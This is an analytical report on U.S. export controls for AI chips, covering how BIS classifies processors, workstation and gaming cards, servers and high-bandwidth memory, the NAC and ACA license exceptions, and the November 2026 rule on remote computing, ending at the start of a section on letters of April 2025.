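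A designer who wanted only AI performance could plausibly keep a 3A090.a chip under the transistor limit, although BIS considered it "very unlikely" that a chip under that limit would be an advanced AI chip. The H100 has a TPP of about 198 per billion transistors. A smaller chip with the same ratio would reach a TPP of 4,800 with about 24 billion transistors, and nearly 5,900 with just under 30 billion. Passing the transistor test would not change the chip's classification, and a foundry that knew its real performance would still have to treat it as controlled, but the test is meant for cases where the foundry does not know.

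The transistor count can also overstate the performance of a large server processor or network switch, which can have far more than 30 billion transistors but do little of the arithmetic that TPP measures. The foundry must then rely on the designer's figures, which it can do only if the designer has the required status.

### How the November 2026 rule narrowed the ways out

For a time it was unclear whether the presumption had any force, because the worldwide license requirement behind it came from the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule. The House Select Committee on China said that, as far as it knew, TSMC and other foundries had kept following the presumption, but in August 2026 the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, asked BIS to settle the question.

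The November rule did so in part. It amends the presumption, which implies that the presumption is still in force. Moolenaar had also suggested a separate worldwide license requirement for foundries to replace the one in the AI Diffusion Rule, but BIS's summary does not mention such a requirement.

The amendment removes both kinds of transistor evidence for certain designers, leaving only the first kind of evidence, so they need approved or authorized status. According to a South Korean trade newspaper report, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), the change affects designers located in, or with an ultimate parent in, the D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries or the five countries that BIS added in November, which include Singapore.

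The aim, according to 이, is to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia, dividing an AI processor into chips that each stay under the transistor limit, and having a Korean or Taiwanese foundry make them. The H100's proportions suggest the scheme could have worked.

The change burdens small designers of ordinary products, who were the main users of the transistor test. A Singaporean start-up with a 10-billion-transistor camera chip could previously rely on a transistor count by its foundry or packager. Singapore is not among the countries whose companies can be authorized designers, so the start-up must now get BIS's approval, or its foundry must get a license wherever 3A090.a chips need one. Foundries and packagers could also lose business. Six of the 24 approved packagers, including Samsung, are South Korean.

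The 2025 rule already made Chinese designers ineligible for approved or authorized status. If that bar still stands, they can no longer rebut the presumption. A phone processor that a Chinese company designs and TSMC makes on a 6-nanometer process would then need a license as though it were a data-center AI chip, however low its TPP. The application would face a presumption of denial because the chip would reach China from Taiwan, while an H100 shipped from the United States could get case-by-case review.

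## When is a workstation or gaming card captured?

Note 2 to 3A090 exempts a chip that is not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters" and has a TPP below 4,800. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) printed the note in full in February 2025. A chip must meet both conditions, so a gaming card with a TPP of 5,000 is not exempt, and neither is a data-center card with a TPP of 2,000. BIS's summary of the November 2026 rule lists no change to Note 2, but the rule amends the control list in other ways, so an exporter should still check the wording.

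Performance density has no effect on the status of a workstation or gaming card. The card's chip falls under 3A090.a if its TPP is 4,800 or more and is exempt if its TPP is lower. The lower class, 3A090.b, therefore covers only data-center chips.

The exemption also carries over to the computer around the chip. Under Note 4, a gaming PC does not become a 4A090 or .z item because of a chip that Note 2 exempts. (Note 4 refers to chips excluded under "Note 2 or 3", but Note 3 only gives examples of chips that 3A090 covers and excludes nothing.)

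### Two cards with the same die

Nvidia's RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card that went on sale in January 2023 for $799, uses the same die design as the L4, the small data-center card in the higher class. Nvidia rates the 4070 Ti at 641 TOPS at 8 bits, with sparsity.

1. Halving 641 gives a dense rate of 320.5 TOPS.
2. Multiplying by 8 bits gives a TPP of 2,564.
3. Dividing by the die area of 294.5 square millimeters gives a density of 8.7.

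The L4's figures are 1,940 and 6.59, both lower than the gaming card's. Both cards meet the numerical thresholds in 3A090.a, but the entry covers only the L4, because Nvidia sells it for data centers.

The label reflects differences between the two cards that matter to a data center. The L4 has no fan and relies on the server's airflow. It draws 72 watts against the 4070 Ti's 285, which gives it about three times the TPP per watt, and it has 24 gigabytes of memory against 12. But 3A090 doesn't measure any of these features, and Nvidia could change them all without changing the die.

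For chips with a TPP above 4,800, the data-center test determines only which license exceptions are available, not whether 3A090 covers them. The L40S, a data-center card, and the RTX 6000 Ada, a workstation card, share a die design and have the same number of active cores and 48 gigabytes of memory each. Their TPPs are 5,864 and 5,828, respectively, so both fall under 3A090.a, but the RTX 6000 Ada qualifies for two license exceptions that the L40S does not.

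### What counts as evidence?

BIS has given exporters little guidance on this. The clearest statement is in the rules for one of those exceptions, BIS's *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*, which require exporters to submit a data sheet or other document "showing how the item is designed and marketed". When BIS added this requirement in April 2024, it described the document as showing the "intended design goal" as well as the marketing. In its earlier guidance, *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023), BIS asks whether the product is for "datacenter or consumer use", which leaves out workstation cards because their buyers are mostly businesses.

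"Not designed or marketed" most naturally means "neither designed nor marketed". On that reading, a chip designed for servers stays a data-center chip even if its maker later advertises it to gamers.

BIS has apparently published nothing on whether drivers, license terms or rack mounting count in deciding whether a card is designed or marketed for data centers. An exporter could still offer them as supporting evidence, and BIS could use them against the exporter. In late 2017 Nvidia added a clause to the license for its GeForce gaming drivers that forbids use in data centers, except for blockchain processing. The clause supports the view that Nvidia doesn't market GeForce cards for data centers, but it is weak evidence of how the cards are designed, because they still work in a server if the buyer ignores the license.

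Cooling is better evidence of whether a card is meant for data centers. Nvidia sells its top workstation card, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, in a Workstation Edition with fans and a Server Edition without them. Both use the same chip, but the Server Edition is plainly for data centers. A workstation card in a rack is harder to judge. Engineering firms often keep workstations in a server room and let staff log in from their desks, and Nvidia's data sheet for the RTX 6000 Ada lists support for software that lets remote users share a card. BIS could read that listing as marketing for data centers, although the card's main market is clearly the desktop.

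Note 2 also leaves unclear whose marketing counts. Nvidia sells gaming chips to companies such as Asus and MSI, which build and advertise their own cards. If one of them promoted an RTX 4070 Ti for servers, that card alone might lose the exemption, or other 4070 Ti cards might lose it too. BIS asks for a model number and a data sheet, which suggests that it looks at the product rather than the die design. Otherwise the L4, which uses the same die design, would have made the 4070 Ti a data-center item too.

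The entry does not even define "datacenter." *Comments of the Semiconductor Industry Association* (2024), which the U.S. chipmakers' trade group sent to BIS, proposed defining it as "a facility that provides shared access to applications and data" using complex network, computing and storage infrastructure. SIA wanted to separate shared facilities that train AI models from "edge" computers, which run finished models close to where people use them. The definition would help a maker of chips for shop cameras, but probably not Nvidia with the L4, which it markets for both edge computers and data centers. The definition might also cover a university's server room.

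### Classifying particular products

Nvidia advertises recent cards by "AI TOPS", which is a sparse rate. On Ada-generation cards, such as the RTX 4090, the figure is for 8-bit numbers, so TPP is four times the advertised rate. On the newer Blackwell cards, it is for 4-bit numbers, so TPP is twice the advertised rate. The 4,800 TPP threshold therefore corresponds to 1,200 advertised TOPS on an Ada card and 2,400 on a Blackwell card.

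| Product | Advertised TOPS (sparse) | Bit length | TPP | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4070 Ti (gaming) | 641 | 8 | 2,564 | Outside |
| RTX 5080 (gaming) | 1,801 | 4 | 3,602 | Outside |
| RTX 4090 (gaming) | 1,321 | 8 | about 5,285 | 3A090.a |
| RTX 5090 (gaming) | 3,352 | 4 | 6,704 | 3A090.a |
| RTX 5000 Ada (workstation) | 1,044 | 8 | about 4,180 | Outside |
| RTX 6000 Ada (workstation) | 1,457 | 8 | 5,828 | 3A090.a |
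| RTX PRO 5000 Blackwell (workstation) | 2,064 | 4 | 4,128 | Outside |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Workstation Edition | 4,000 | 4 | about 8,000 | 3A090.a |
| DGX Spark (desktop AI computer) | 1,000 | 4 | about 2,000 | Outside |

In each of these generations, the threshold is just below Nvidia's fastest cards. The RTX 4090 exceeds it by about 10 percent, while the RTX 5080, the second-fastest gaming card of its generation, is 25 percent below it.

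The gap between the RTX 4090 and the RTX 6000 Ada is wider in training than in TPP. Nvidia halves the speed of its gaming cards when they multiply 16-bit numbers and keep the running total in 32 bits, as is common in training. In that mode the RTX 4090 reaches about 165 TFLOPS and the RTX 6000 Ada about 364. The length of the running total does not count toward TPP, so the 4090 is classified by its faster mode, which keeps a 16-bit total. If BIS used the 32-bit mode instead, the 4090's TPP would be about 2,640 and it would be exempt.

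The DGX Spark is a desktop computer, about 15 centimeters square with 128 gigabytes of memory, that Nvidia sells to developers for running AI models. Its chip has a TPP of about 2,000 and is exempt as long as it is not a data-center product. The name slightly complicates this, because Nvidia otherwise uses "DGX" mainly for data-center systems. If BIS decided that Nvidia also marketed the Spark for data centers, the chip would need more than 625 square millimeters of logic to stay outside both classes, and it is probably much smaller than that.

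### License Exceptions NAC and ACA

BIS created the license exception Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) in 2023 for what it called "Consumer-Grade ICs With AI Capabilities", then split it in two in April 2024. NAC now requires notice to BIS and covers exports and reexports to China, the other D:5 countries and Macau, and to companies based in any of these places. The second exception, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), covers other destinations in country groups D:1 and D:4 and requires no notice.

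The same products qualify for both:

| Chip | Class | NAC or ACA? |
|---|---|---|
| Not for data centers, TPP below 4,800 | Outside | Not needed |
| Not for data centers, TPP of 4,800 or more | 3A090.a | Yes |
| For data centers, lower class | 3A090.b | Yes |
| For data centers, higher class | 3A090.a | No |

SIA objected that the last row excludes data-center chips with a TPP below 4,800 and a high density, such as the L4, for no "national-security-based or other logical reason." BIS had explained that it was concerned about buyers who combine many small chips. SIA's complaint is stronger against the third row, since a buyer could combine the faster L40s in the same way.

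Suppose a U.S. exporter wants to sell 40 RTX PRO 6000 Workstation Edition cards to an animation studio in Shanghai. Under the 2024 text of NAC, the steps are:

1. Check that the card is eligible. Its TPP is about 8,000 and Nvidia does not sell this edition for data centers, so it is.
2. Check the buyer and the intended use. NAC is unavailable if part 744 or 746 of the EAR separately requires a license. Part 744 includes the Entity List and the rules on military users, and part 746 contains embargoes.
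3. Obtain a written purchase order before shipping. Commercial samples do not need one, but they still require notice to BIS.
4. Notify BIS online at least 25 calendar days before the export. The notice must include the card's TPP, density and data sheet, the parties, the quantity and value, and the expected use.
5. Wait for BIS to answer. BIS may ask for a license application at any point in the 25 days. If it doesn't, its tracking system shows on the 25th day either a confirmation number or a refusal.
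6. Put the confirmation number in the customs filing and ship.

An exporter cannot treat BIS's silence before the 25th day as permission. The count of days also stops if Congress fails to fund the government, as in October and November 2025, or if a disaster or a computer failure of more than a day interrupts BIS's work.

One notice can cover several shipments of the same item to the same user, up to the quantity and value stated, and the exporter may base those figures on estimated sales. Each shipment still needs a purchase order. The confirmation applies only to the exporter who filed, so another supplier selling the same card to the same user must file its own notice. An exporter who does not know the card's performance density can authorize BIS to ask the manufacturer.

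Meeting the technical limits does not guarantee approval. BIS and other agencies also review the quantity, the user and the use, so BIS declined to publish a list of eligible chips. SIA called NAC "effectively a new license requirement". That seems largely right, though the 25-day limit makes NAC faster and more predictable than an ordinary license application. If BIS refuses, the exporter can still apply for a license. BIS reviews these applications case by case because it considers the chips less sensitive.

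NAC suits a studio better than the consumers BIS said it was for, because each notice can list only one end user and a distributor may not be a party to it. Gaming cards normally pass through distributors and shops to buyers the exporter never meets, so an exporter could hardly use the exception to stock a Chinese retailer with RTX 5090s.

If the studio were a Saudi company in Riyadh, the exporter could use ACA, which is much simpler. It would need a purchase order and a check under parts 744 and 746, but could then ship without notifying BIS. ACA also covers transfers within China, so if the Shanghai studio later sold its cards to another Chinese company, BIS would not review the second buyer in advance. The Entity List and the rules on military use would still apply.

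The exclusions work in the same way for both exceptions:

- Embargoes take precedence. In 2024 BIS gave Belarus, Cuba, Iran, Russia and Syria as examples of countries where neither exception was available.
- A buyer on the Entity List cannot receive the cards under either exception if its listing requires a license for them.
- A Chinese company cannot use ACA to buy through a foreign subsidiary, but it can use NAC. BIS (2026) allowed for such exceptions in its May guidance on sales to these companies.

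SIA asked BIS to drop the notice for Chinese-owned buyers outside China. BIS instead specified in the April 2024 text that the notice applies to them "wherever located".

### Did the November 2026 rule change the exceptions?

Both exceptions probably remain in force, but their exact wording is less certain. BIS's summary of the rule does not mention them, and they predate the AI Diffusion Rule, so its rescission would not by itself abolish them. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) reported that the Diffusion Rule had revised both, and the rescission has presumably reversed at least some of those changes. An exporter should read § 740.8 as amended on 19 November 2026 before relying on either exception.

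The November rule extended the license requirement to five countries, including Singapore, none of which is in group D:1, D:4 or D:5. Unless BIS also widened ACA, a Singaporean game studio could not receive an RTX 5090 under NAC or ACA, while a Chinese-owned studio in Singapore could receive one under NAC. BIS is unlikely to have intended this.

The new limit on remote computing also narrows both exceptions. BIS put the limit in part 744, so neither exception overrides it under the 2024 text. The limit covers both gaming and data-center chips once 3A090 applies to them. About 1,790 RTX 5090s would reach the aggregate TPP of 12,000,000.

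### Is marketing a sensible test?

The main criticism of the data-center test is that the seller chooses how to market a chip, and the same die can do the same calculations however it is marketed. The exemption in Note 2 also doesn't depend on what the buyer does with the cards, so RTX 5080s remain exempt even if a company fills a warehouse with them, unless a separate control on the buyer or the use applies. In 2023, BIS asked for comments on how to define chips "not designed or marketed" for data centers more specifically, but its February 2025 text still had no definition.

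A purely technical line would catch far more consumer products. BIS said it added Note 2 so that the expanded limits would not "increasingly control" chips outside data centers as technology improved. Without the note, 3A090.a would cover the RTX 5070, a mid-range gaming card that Nvidia launched at $549 in 2025. Its TPP is about 1,976 and its die area is about 263 square millimeters, which gives a performance density of 7.5. Every faster gaming card in that generation would also be covered, and BIS would have to process licenses or notices for ordinary PC parts.

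That reply is a good argument against applying the existing limits to every chip, but it does not rule out a different technical measure that separates the two markets better. BIS's request for comments suggests that it was open to one. SIA did not propose a number and recommended further discussion in a technical committee. It also proposed exempting any chip that shops sell to the public without restriction and that users can install themselves. This would exempt the RTX 5090, but it would not address the criticism, because the seller also chooses where to sell. Read literally, the proposal might even exempt the plug-in version of the H100, since some online shops sell it and anyone with a suitable server can install it.

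Marketing can exempt a chip only if its TPP is below 4,800, which is slightly less than the A100's. Nvidia therefore could not exempt the H100 by calling it a gaming card. The new label might make the H100 eligible for NAC if BIS accepted it, but the chip's server design makes that unlikely. A seller that uses this exemption also cannot openly promote the card to data-center customers.

A workstation card under the limit can still be more powerful than a controlled card. The RTX PRO 5000 Blackwell has a TPP of 4,128 and at least 48 gigabytes of memory, but it is exempt because Nvidia sells it for workstations. 3A090.a covers the L4, which has less than half the TPP and half the memory.

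## When is a server, cluster or supercomputer captured?

A computer normally comes under the controls because it contains a controlled chip. Entry 4A090 covers computers, circuit boards and components that contain at least one 3A090 chip. A 3A090.a chip puts the computer in 4A090.a, and a 3A090.b chip puts it in 4A090.b. The entry sets no threshold for the chips' combined speed.

If another entry already covers the computer, the .z paragraph of that entry applies instead. In August 2026, the license application rules in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748* listed seven such paragraphs for hardware: one for chips (3A001.z), three for computers (4A003.z, 4A004.z and 4A005.z), and three for products that handle encryption or other information security (5A002.z, 5A004.z and 5A992.z). The other two of the nine .z paragraphs cover software. Most modern servers encrypt data, so an AI server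 often falls under 5A992.z.

### A server, a workstation and a laptop

Nvidia's DGX H100 is a server with eight H100 SXM modules. It falls under 4A090.a or the equivalent .z paragraph, and would even if it had only one module.

A desktop workstation with a single RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Workstation Edition falls in the same class as the DGX but, unlike the DGX, can qualify for NAC and ACA. If the seller ships the workstation without the card, only the card needs a license or an exception under these rules.

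The fastest gaming laptops of 2025 use Nvidia's RTX 5090 Laptop GPU. Nvidia advertises it at 1,824 TOPS, a sparse 4-bit rate, so its TPP is 3,648. Because that is below 4,800 and the chip is not for data centers, neither the chip nor the laptop is covered. The desktop RTX 5090, which uses a larger die, is covered.

The laptop is classified under an ordinary entry such as 4A994.l, the computer counterpart of 3A991.p. In 2023 BIS made items in both entries eligible for License Exception Consumer Communication Devices, which allows, for example, sales of everyday electronics to Cuba.

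The combined TPP matters when the seller applies for a license, because the applicant must add up the TPP of every chip, according to CustomsMobile's text. The total for one DGX H100 is 126,656. The applicant must also attach a purchase order, and BIS generally licenses no more than the quantity ordered. The November 2026 rule also amends this part of the regulations, so the details may have changed.

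### Eight cards just under the limit

4A090 does not cover a machine built from eight gaming cards with a TPP of 4,750 each, because no single card reaches 4,800. Adding more of these cards would not change that, even though the eight together already have a TPP of 38,000, more than the 31,664 of two H100s.

The RTX 5090 D V2, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, is such a card. It has a TPP of 4,750 and 24 gigabytes of memory. Eight of them have 192 gigabytes in total, compared with 160 for two H100s.

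As with the L4, the sum overstates how useful the gaming cards would be for training a large model, because their slow links would hold them back. The builder would also have to be careful about advertising, because the card's performance density is about 6.3, and the card would fall under 3A090.a if BIS decided that it was for data centers.

BIS's chip-by-chip classification is practical because a distributor who sells one card can read its data sheet but usually can't know how many others the buyer has. Three other rules are based on the whole machine or cluster, each with a different measure.

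### Adjusted peak performance

Entry 4A003 is older than the AI chip controls and covers fast computers in general. It uses adjusted peak performance (APP), which counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more:

**APP = sum of (weight × 64-bit TFLOPS) over the processors**

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which some traditional supercomputers use, and 0.3 for other processors. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT). BIS has raised the limit several times, and it now appears to be 70 WT. An exporter whose computer is near that figure should check the entry.

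An H100 SXM does about 67 TFLOPS at 64 bits, which gives 20 WT at the lower weight. The eight in a DGX total about 161 WT, well over the limit. Eight B300s total only about 3 WT because they are far slower at 64 bits, and the eight gaming cards total about 4 WT.

APP also usually covers only a single machine. It combines processors that share memory through hardware, but not those connected by an ordinary network. Each server in a 1,000-server cluster therefore has its own APP, which isn't added to the others.

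For AI servers, 4A003 now mostly adds paperwork. The text on CustomsMobile requires license applications for Category 4 computers to state the APP. It also requires a security safeguard plan, signed by the end user, for high-performance computers going to "Computer Tier 3", a group that includes China.

### The supercomputer rule

The controls in section 744.23 of the EAR depend on what the buyer is building. The section defines a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or at least 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is 1,000 TFLOPS. The volume equals that of 400 racks, each 4 feet by 4 feet and 6.5 feet high, on 6,400 square feet of floor.

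The volume limit excludes very few modern clusters. A 100-petaflop cluster spread across 400 racks would average 0.25 petaflops per rack, less than half the roughly 0.54 petaflops of a single DGX H100.

An exporter needs a license if it knows that its goods will go into a supercomputer in Macau or a D:5 country, or will be used to develop, operate or repair one. In 2023, BIS extended the rule from China and Macau to all of group D:5. A commenter asked for more time before such rules take effect, but BIS replied that delaying the 2022 rule by six months, for example, would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for future supercomputers. BIS delayed most of the 2023 changes by 30 days. Neither BIS's summary of the November 2026 rule nor Morrison Foerster's list of changes mentions a change to the supercomputer limits.

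This rule covers lightly controlled items such as 3A991 chips and 4A994 computers, so it is the main restriction on the eight-card machines. The RTX 5090 D V2 delivers about 105 TFLOPS at 32 bits, so 1,910 of them in one hall in Shanghai would exceed 200 petaflops. Anyone who knowingly supplied cards for that hall would need a license, although the same cards don't need one under 3A090.

For AI chips the measure gives odd results:

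| Chip | Number needed for a "supercomputer" | Which limit it reaches first | Their combined TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM | 1,493 | 64-bit | 23.6 million |
| B300 | about 2,700 | 32-bit | about 160 million |
| RTX 5090 D V2 | 1,910 | 32-bit | 9.1 million |

A cluster of B300s can have almost seven times as much AI computing power as a cluster of H100s before it meets the definition of a supercomputer. The definition was clearly written for scientific computing, where 64-bit arithmetic matters most.

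The 32-bit figures are somewhat uncertain because Nvidia's Tensor Cores have a mode called TF32, which accepts 32-bit numbers but rounds them to 19 bits before multiplying. The H100 does about 495 TFLOPS in this mode. If BIS counted TF32 as 32-bit computing, about 405 H100s would reach the supercomputer threshold.

### The November 2026 limit on remote computing

Wiley's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, notes that in 2014 BIS reaffirmed its view that renting out computing power is not an export.

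The new § 744.24 works around that view by regulating the hardware. An exporter needs a license if it knows that a controlled item is for a data center, anywhere in the world, that will give companies based in a D:5 country or Macau access to an aggregate TPP of more than 12,000,000. A company counts as based in one of these places if its ultimate parent is. "Knowledge" under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter can't avoid the rule by declining to ask. BIS expects chip exporters and data centers to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners.

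| Chip | TPP | Number needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 SXM or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 40,000 | 301 |
| B300 | 60,000 | 201 |

Three of Nvidia's current racks, which hold 72 B300s each, are enough.

According to Morrison Foerster, the rule covers 3A090 chips other than high-bandwidth memory, 4A090 computers, the related .z items, and the associated software and technology. A data center of any size built entirely from RTX 5090 D V2 cards would therefore fall outside the rule. The firm also says that the *de minimis* allowance, under which a small share of controlled U.S. content does not bring a foreign product under the EAR, does not apply.

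**Linked data centers.** The rule counts data centers together toward the limit if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". Two sites with 400 H100s each for the same Chinese customer have a combined TPP of about 12.7 million, so the operator would need a license if they are linked, but not if they run separately. It is less clear whether the operator needs a license if it keeps the sites apart but the customer's own software divides a job between them.

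**Changes of use.** If a Norwegian operator buys 1,000 H100s to serve a German carmaker, and a Chinese company takes over the whole contract two years later, the new use counts as an in-country transfer even though the chips have not moved. The operator therefore needs a license. This applies even to an operator that had no part in the original export.

**Recommender systems.** The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or posts that a shop or social network shows each user. A Chinese video app could rent 2,000 H100s to run its feed without a license. If it moved 800 of them to training a chatbot, the exception would no longer cover those 800, which are enough to exceed the limit on their own. The operator may find the change hard to notice, because the hardware is the same and the customer controls the software.

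**The 90-day deadline.** A data center that supplied more than the limit before the rule was published must get a license within 90 days if it wants to continue. The deadline is 17 February 2027, four weeks after comments close, so operators will probably have to apply before BIS answers any comments. An operator that misses it will "face future export restrictions", which threatens its future chip purchases but does not by itself require it to shut down the chips it already has. Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements "contestable". Goods already on their way when the rule took effect have a separate, conditional grace period of 30 days.

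BIS reviews applications under § 744.24 case by case. It threatens import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status under U.S. export rules for countries that tolerate evasion.

The rule does not cover data centers in the United States, because chips that stay there are never exported. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that a Chinese company can therefore legally build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad.

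The market reacted within weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite press reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and that banks have paused related loans. Some of this must be due to the new license requirement for those countries, which took effect the same day. Asian data centers are also looking for American customers (Stan 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*).

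### Two clusters, tested against each rule

Most university clusters are too small for any of the rules on totals to apply. A German university with 96 H100s has an aggregate TPP of about 1.5 million, so it could give a Chinese partner university access to all of them and stay far below the limit.

The table shows two larger examples. In the first, a university in Shanghai buys 240 of the eight-card machines, or 1,920 RTX 5090 D V2 cards in total. In the second, a Chinese company rents 1,000 H100s from a Norwegian cloud provider in Norway.

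| Rule | University cluster in Shanghai | Rented cluster in Norway |
|---|---|---|
| 4A090 or .z | Not covered: every chip is below 4,800 | Covered, but a sale to a Norwegian company in Norway needs no license on this ground |
| 4A003 (APP) | Below the limit: about 4 WT per machine | Above the limit: about 161 WT per server |
| § 744.23 (supercomputers) | **License needed**: about 201 petaflops at 32 bits | Does not apply: Norway is not in D:5, and the cluster has only 67 petaflops at 64 bits |
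| § 744.24 (remote computing) | Does not apply: the cards are not controlled items | **License needed**: aggregate TPP of about 15.8 million |

The 4A003 result for Norway has little practical effect, because a long-standing license exception, also called APP, covers many computers sent to friendly countries. In the last row, whoever exports or transfers the H100s has to apply for the license, not the Chinese company. The applicant could be the server maker or, after a change of use, the cloud provider.

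Small adjustments could change both results. If the university bought 12 fewer machines, it would have 1,824 cards and about 191 petaflops, and would need no license under § 744.23. If the Chinese company rented 750 H100s, § 744.24 would not apply.

### Is 12,000,000 the right number?

Direct objections to the figure are hard to find so far, but the comment period is still open. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the method of adding up computing power as key issues for companies to raise, but does not propose a different figure.

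It is unclear whether the limit applies to each customer separately or to all customers together. BIS's summary of § 744.24 refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" based in D:5 or Macau, and in another to "companies". If the limit applies to each customer, a data center could serve ten unrelated Chinese companies with 500 H100s each. If it applies to all of them together, the second such customer would put the operator over the limit. A combined limit suits the aim of restricting what a data center supplies, while a limit per customer suits the aim of restricting what any one developer can train.

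On either reading, the limit applies to each data center, so a customer can spread its work across several. A Chinese company could rent 757 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, for a total of 7,570. Splitting the chips this way would make it awkward to train one model, but would hardly affect running copies of a finished one.

TPP is also a measure of speed, so the limit does not depend on how long the chips run. A company that rents 700 H100s for three years stays under the limit, even though it does thousands of times more computing than a company that exceeds it by renting 1,000 for an afternoon.

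The figure is low for a limit on training. Meta reported that training its largest Llama 3 model took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. A cluster of 758 H100s running at 40 percent of its 16-bit peak would need about four years to perform that many. A cloud provider could reasonably object that the rule covers customers who could not train a frontier model in a useful amount of time.

But BIS also wants to restrict the running of advanced models, and the figure looks high for that purpose. A model of that size fits on one eight-GPU H100 server if it uses 8-bit numbers, so a company could run 94 copies on 752 H100s without anyone needing a license. With a capable model, that many copies could carry out a lot of cyber-espionage, which BIS lists among the dangers.

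The limit is also hard to reconcile with the rules on buying, although BIS describes the November rule as "further aligning" remote access with the controls on physical shipments. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Frankfurt needs a license to buy a single H100 and would almost certainly not get one. The same subsidiary can rent 757 H100s from a German data center without a license, and an application to rent more gets case-by-case review.

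## Why does memory bandwidth now matter as well as computing speed?

A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For every token, the processor has to fetch from memory the model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training. Fetching a weight usually takes much longer than doing the arithmetic with it. The speed of text generation therefore often depends on memory bandwidth, the amount of data that can pass between memory and processor each second. Neither TPP nor performance density measures memory bandwidth.

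### From bandwidth to tokens per second

For a single user, the highest possible speed is:

**Tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights**

A model with 70 billion weights, each stored in 8 bits (one byte), takes up 70 gigabytes, which just fits in the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory.

1. The H100's memory supplies 3,350 gigabytes per second, enough to read all the weights about 48 times. The limit is therefore 48 tokens per second.
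2. Each weight needs one multiply-accumulate, or two operations, so a token takes 140 billion operations. At its peak 8-bit rate of 1,979 TFLOPS, the H100 could do the arithmetic for about 14,000 tokens per second.

The Tensor Cores would be idle more than 99 percent of the time. Doubling the chip's TPP would not speed up the text at all, while doubling its bandwidth would make it twice as fast. (Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, in which case only those count.)

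Operators get more output from a chip by serving many users together, because one pass through the weights can produce a token for each of them. But the chip also stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a conversation and must reread them for each new token. Users cannot share these results. In a model built like Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 3, the results for a 10,000-token conversation take up about 1.6 gigabytes at 8 bits per value. An H100 that already holds the weights has room for six such conversations.

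Computing speed, rather than memory bandwidth, is normally the limit in training and in reading a user's prompt, because the chip handles thousands of tokens for each pass through the weights. Generating text has become a larger share of the work since developers introduced reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens before they answer. Training these models also involves generating text, because developers have them write many attempts at the same problem.

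### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after BIS tightened its limits in October 2023. The chip uses the same die as the H100, but Nvidia cut its peak 8-bit speed to 296 TFLOPS. That gives it a TPP of 2,368 and a performance density of 2.9, just outside both classes. If it were 1.4 percent faster, it would fall under 3A090.b.

Nvidia gave the H20 85 percent less computing speed than the H100, but more and faster memory. The table shows the calculation above for both chips, using the same 70-gigabyte model.

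| | H20 | H100 SXM |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| Memory | 96 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4,000 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s |
| Maximum speed for one user | 57 tokens/s | 48 tokens/s |
| 10,000-token conversations that fit | 15 | 6 |
| Maximum total speed with those conversations | about 630 tokens/s | about 250 tokens/s |
| Minimum time to read a 10,000-token prompt | 4.7 seconds | 0.7 seconds |

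The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's computing speed but can generate two and a half times as much text. This comparison somewhat favors the H20, because the model's weights nearly fill a single H100 and leave little memory for conversations. If eight chips share one copy of the model, there is room for hundreds of conversations, and the two types generate about the same amount of text, by which point the H20 has reached the limit of its computing speed. The H100 is still far better for training and for work with long prompts and short answers.

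### Memory sold on its own

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the first U.S. control on memory for AI chips in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits next to the processor in most large AI chips, but did not restrict the H20. BIS argued that advanced AI models need HBM's capacity and bandwidth, and cited much the same dangers as for the chips themselves. Exporters had to comply from 31 December 2024.

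The new class, 3A090.c, covers memory with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter:

**Memory bandwidth density = memory bandwidth ÷ area of the package or stack**

Each of the H100's memory stacks supplies about 670 gigabytes per second from a little over 100 square millimeters, a density of about 6 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. Even HBM2, which dates from 2016, reaches almost 3. A recent graphics-memory chip of the kind used in gaming cards supplies about 128 gigabytes per second from a package of roughly 170 square millimeters, or about 0.75. The limit is therefore well below the density of high-bandwidth memory and well above that of graphics memory.

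BIS required a license to ship HBM to Macau or a D:5 country. The control mainly affects Chinese chip designers such as Huawei, which can have processors made in China but have depended on South Korean companies for HBM.

3A090.c does not cover HBM that is already in a package with a processor, if the package is mainly for processing. BIS classifies that package as a chip, based on its TPP and density. This avoids classifying every AI accelerator twice, but a Chinese company could freely import 96 gigabytes of HBM inside an H20 while being barred from importing the same stacks on their own. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that some intermediaries had packaged Samsung's HBM with a cheap logic die and shipped it to China, where the buyer could detach the memory and reuse it.

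### The letters of April 2025

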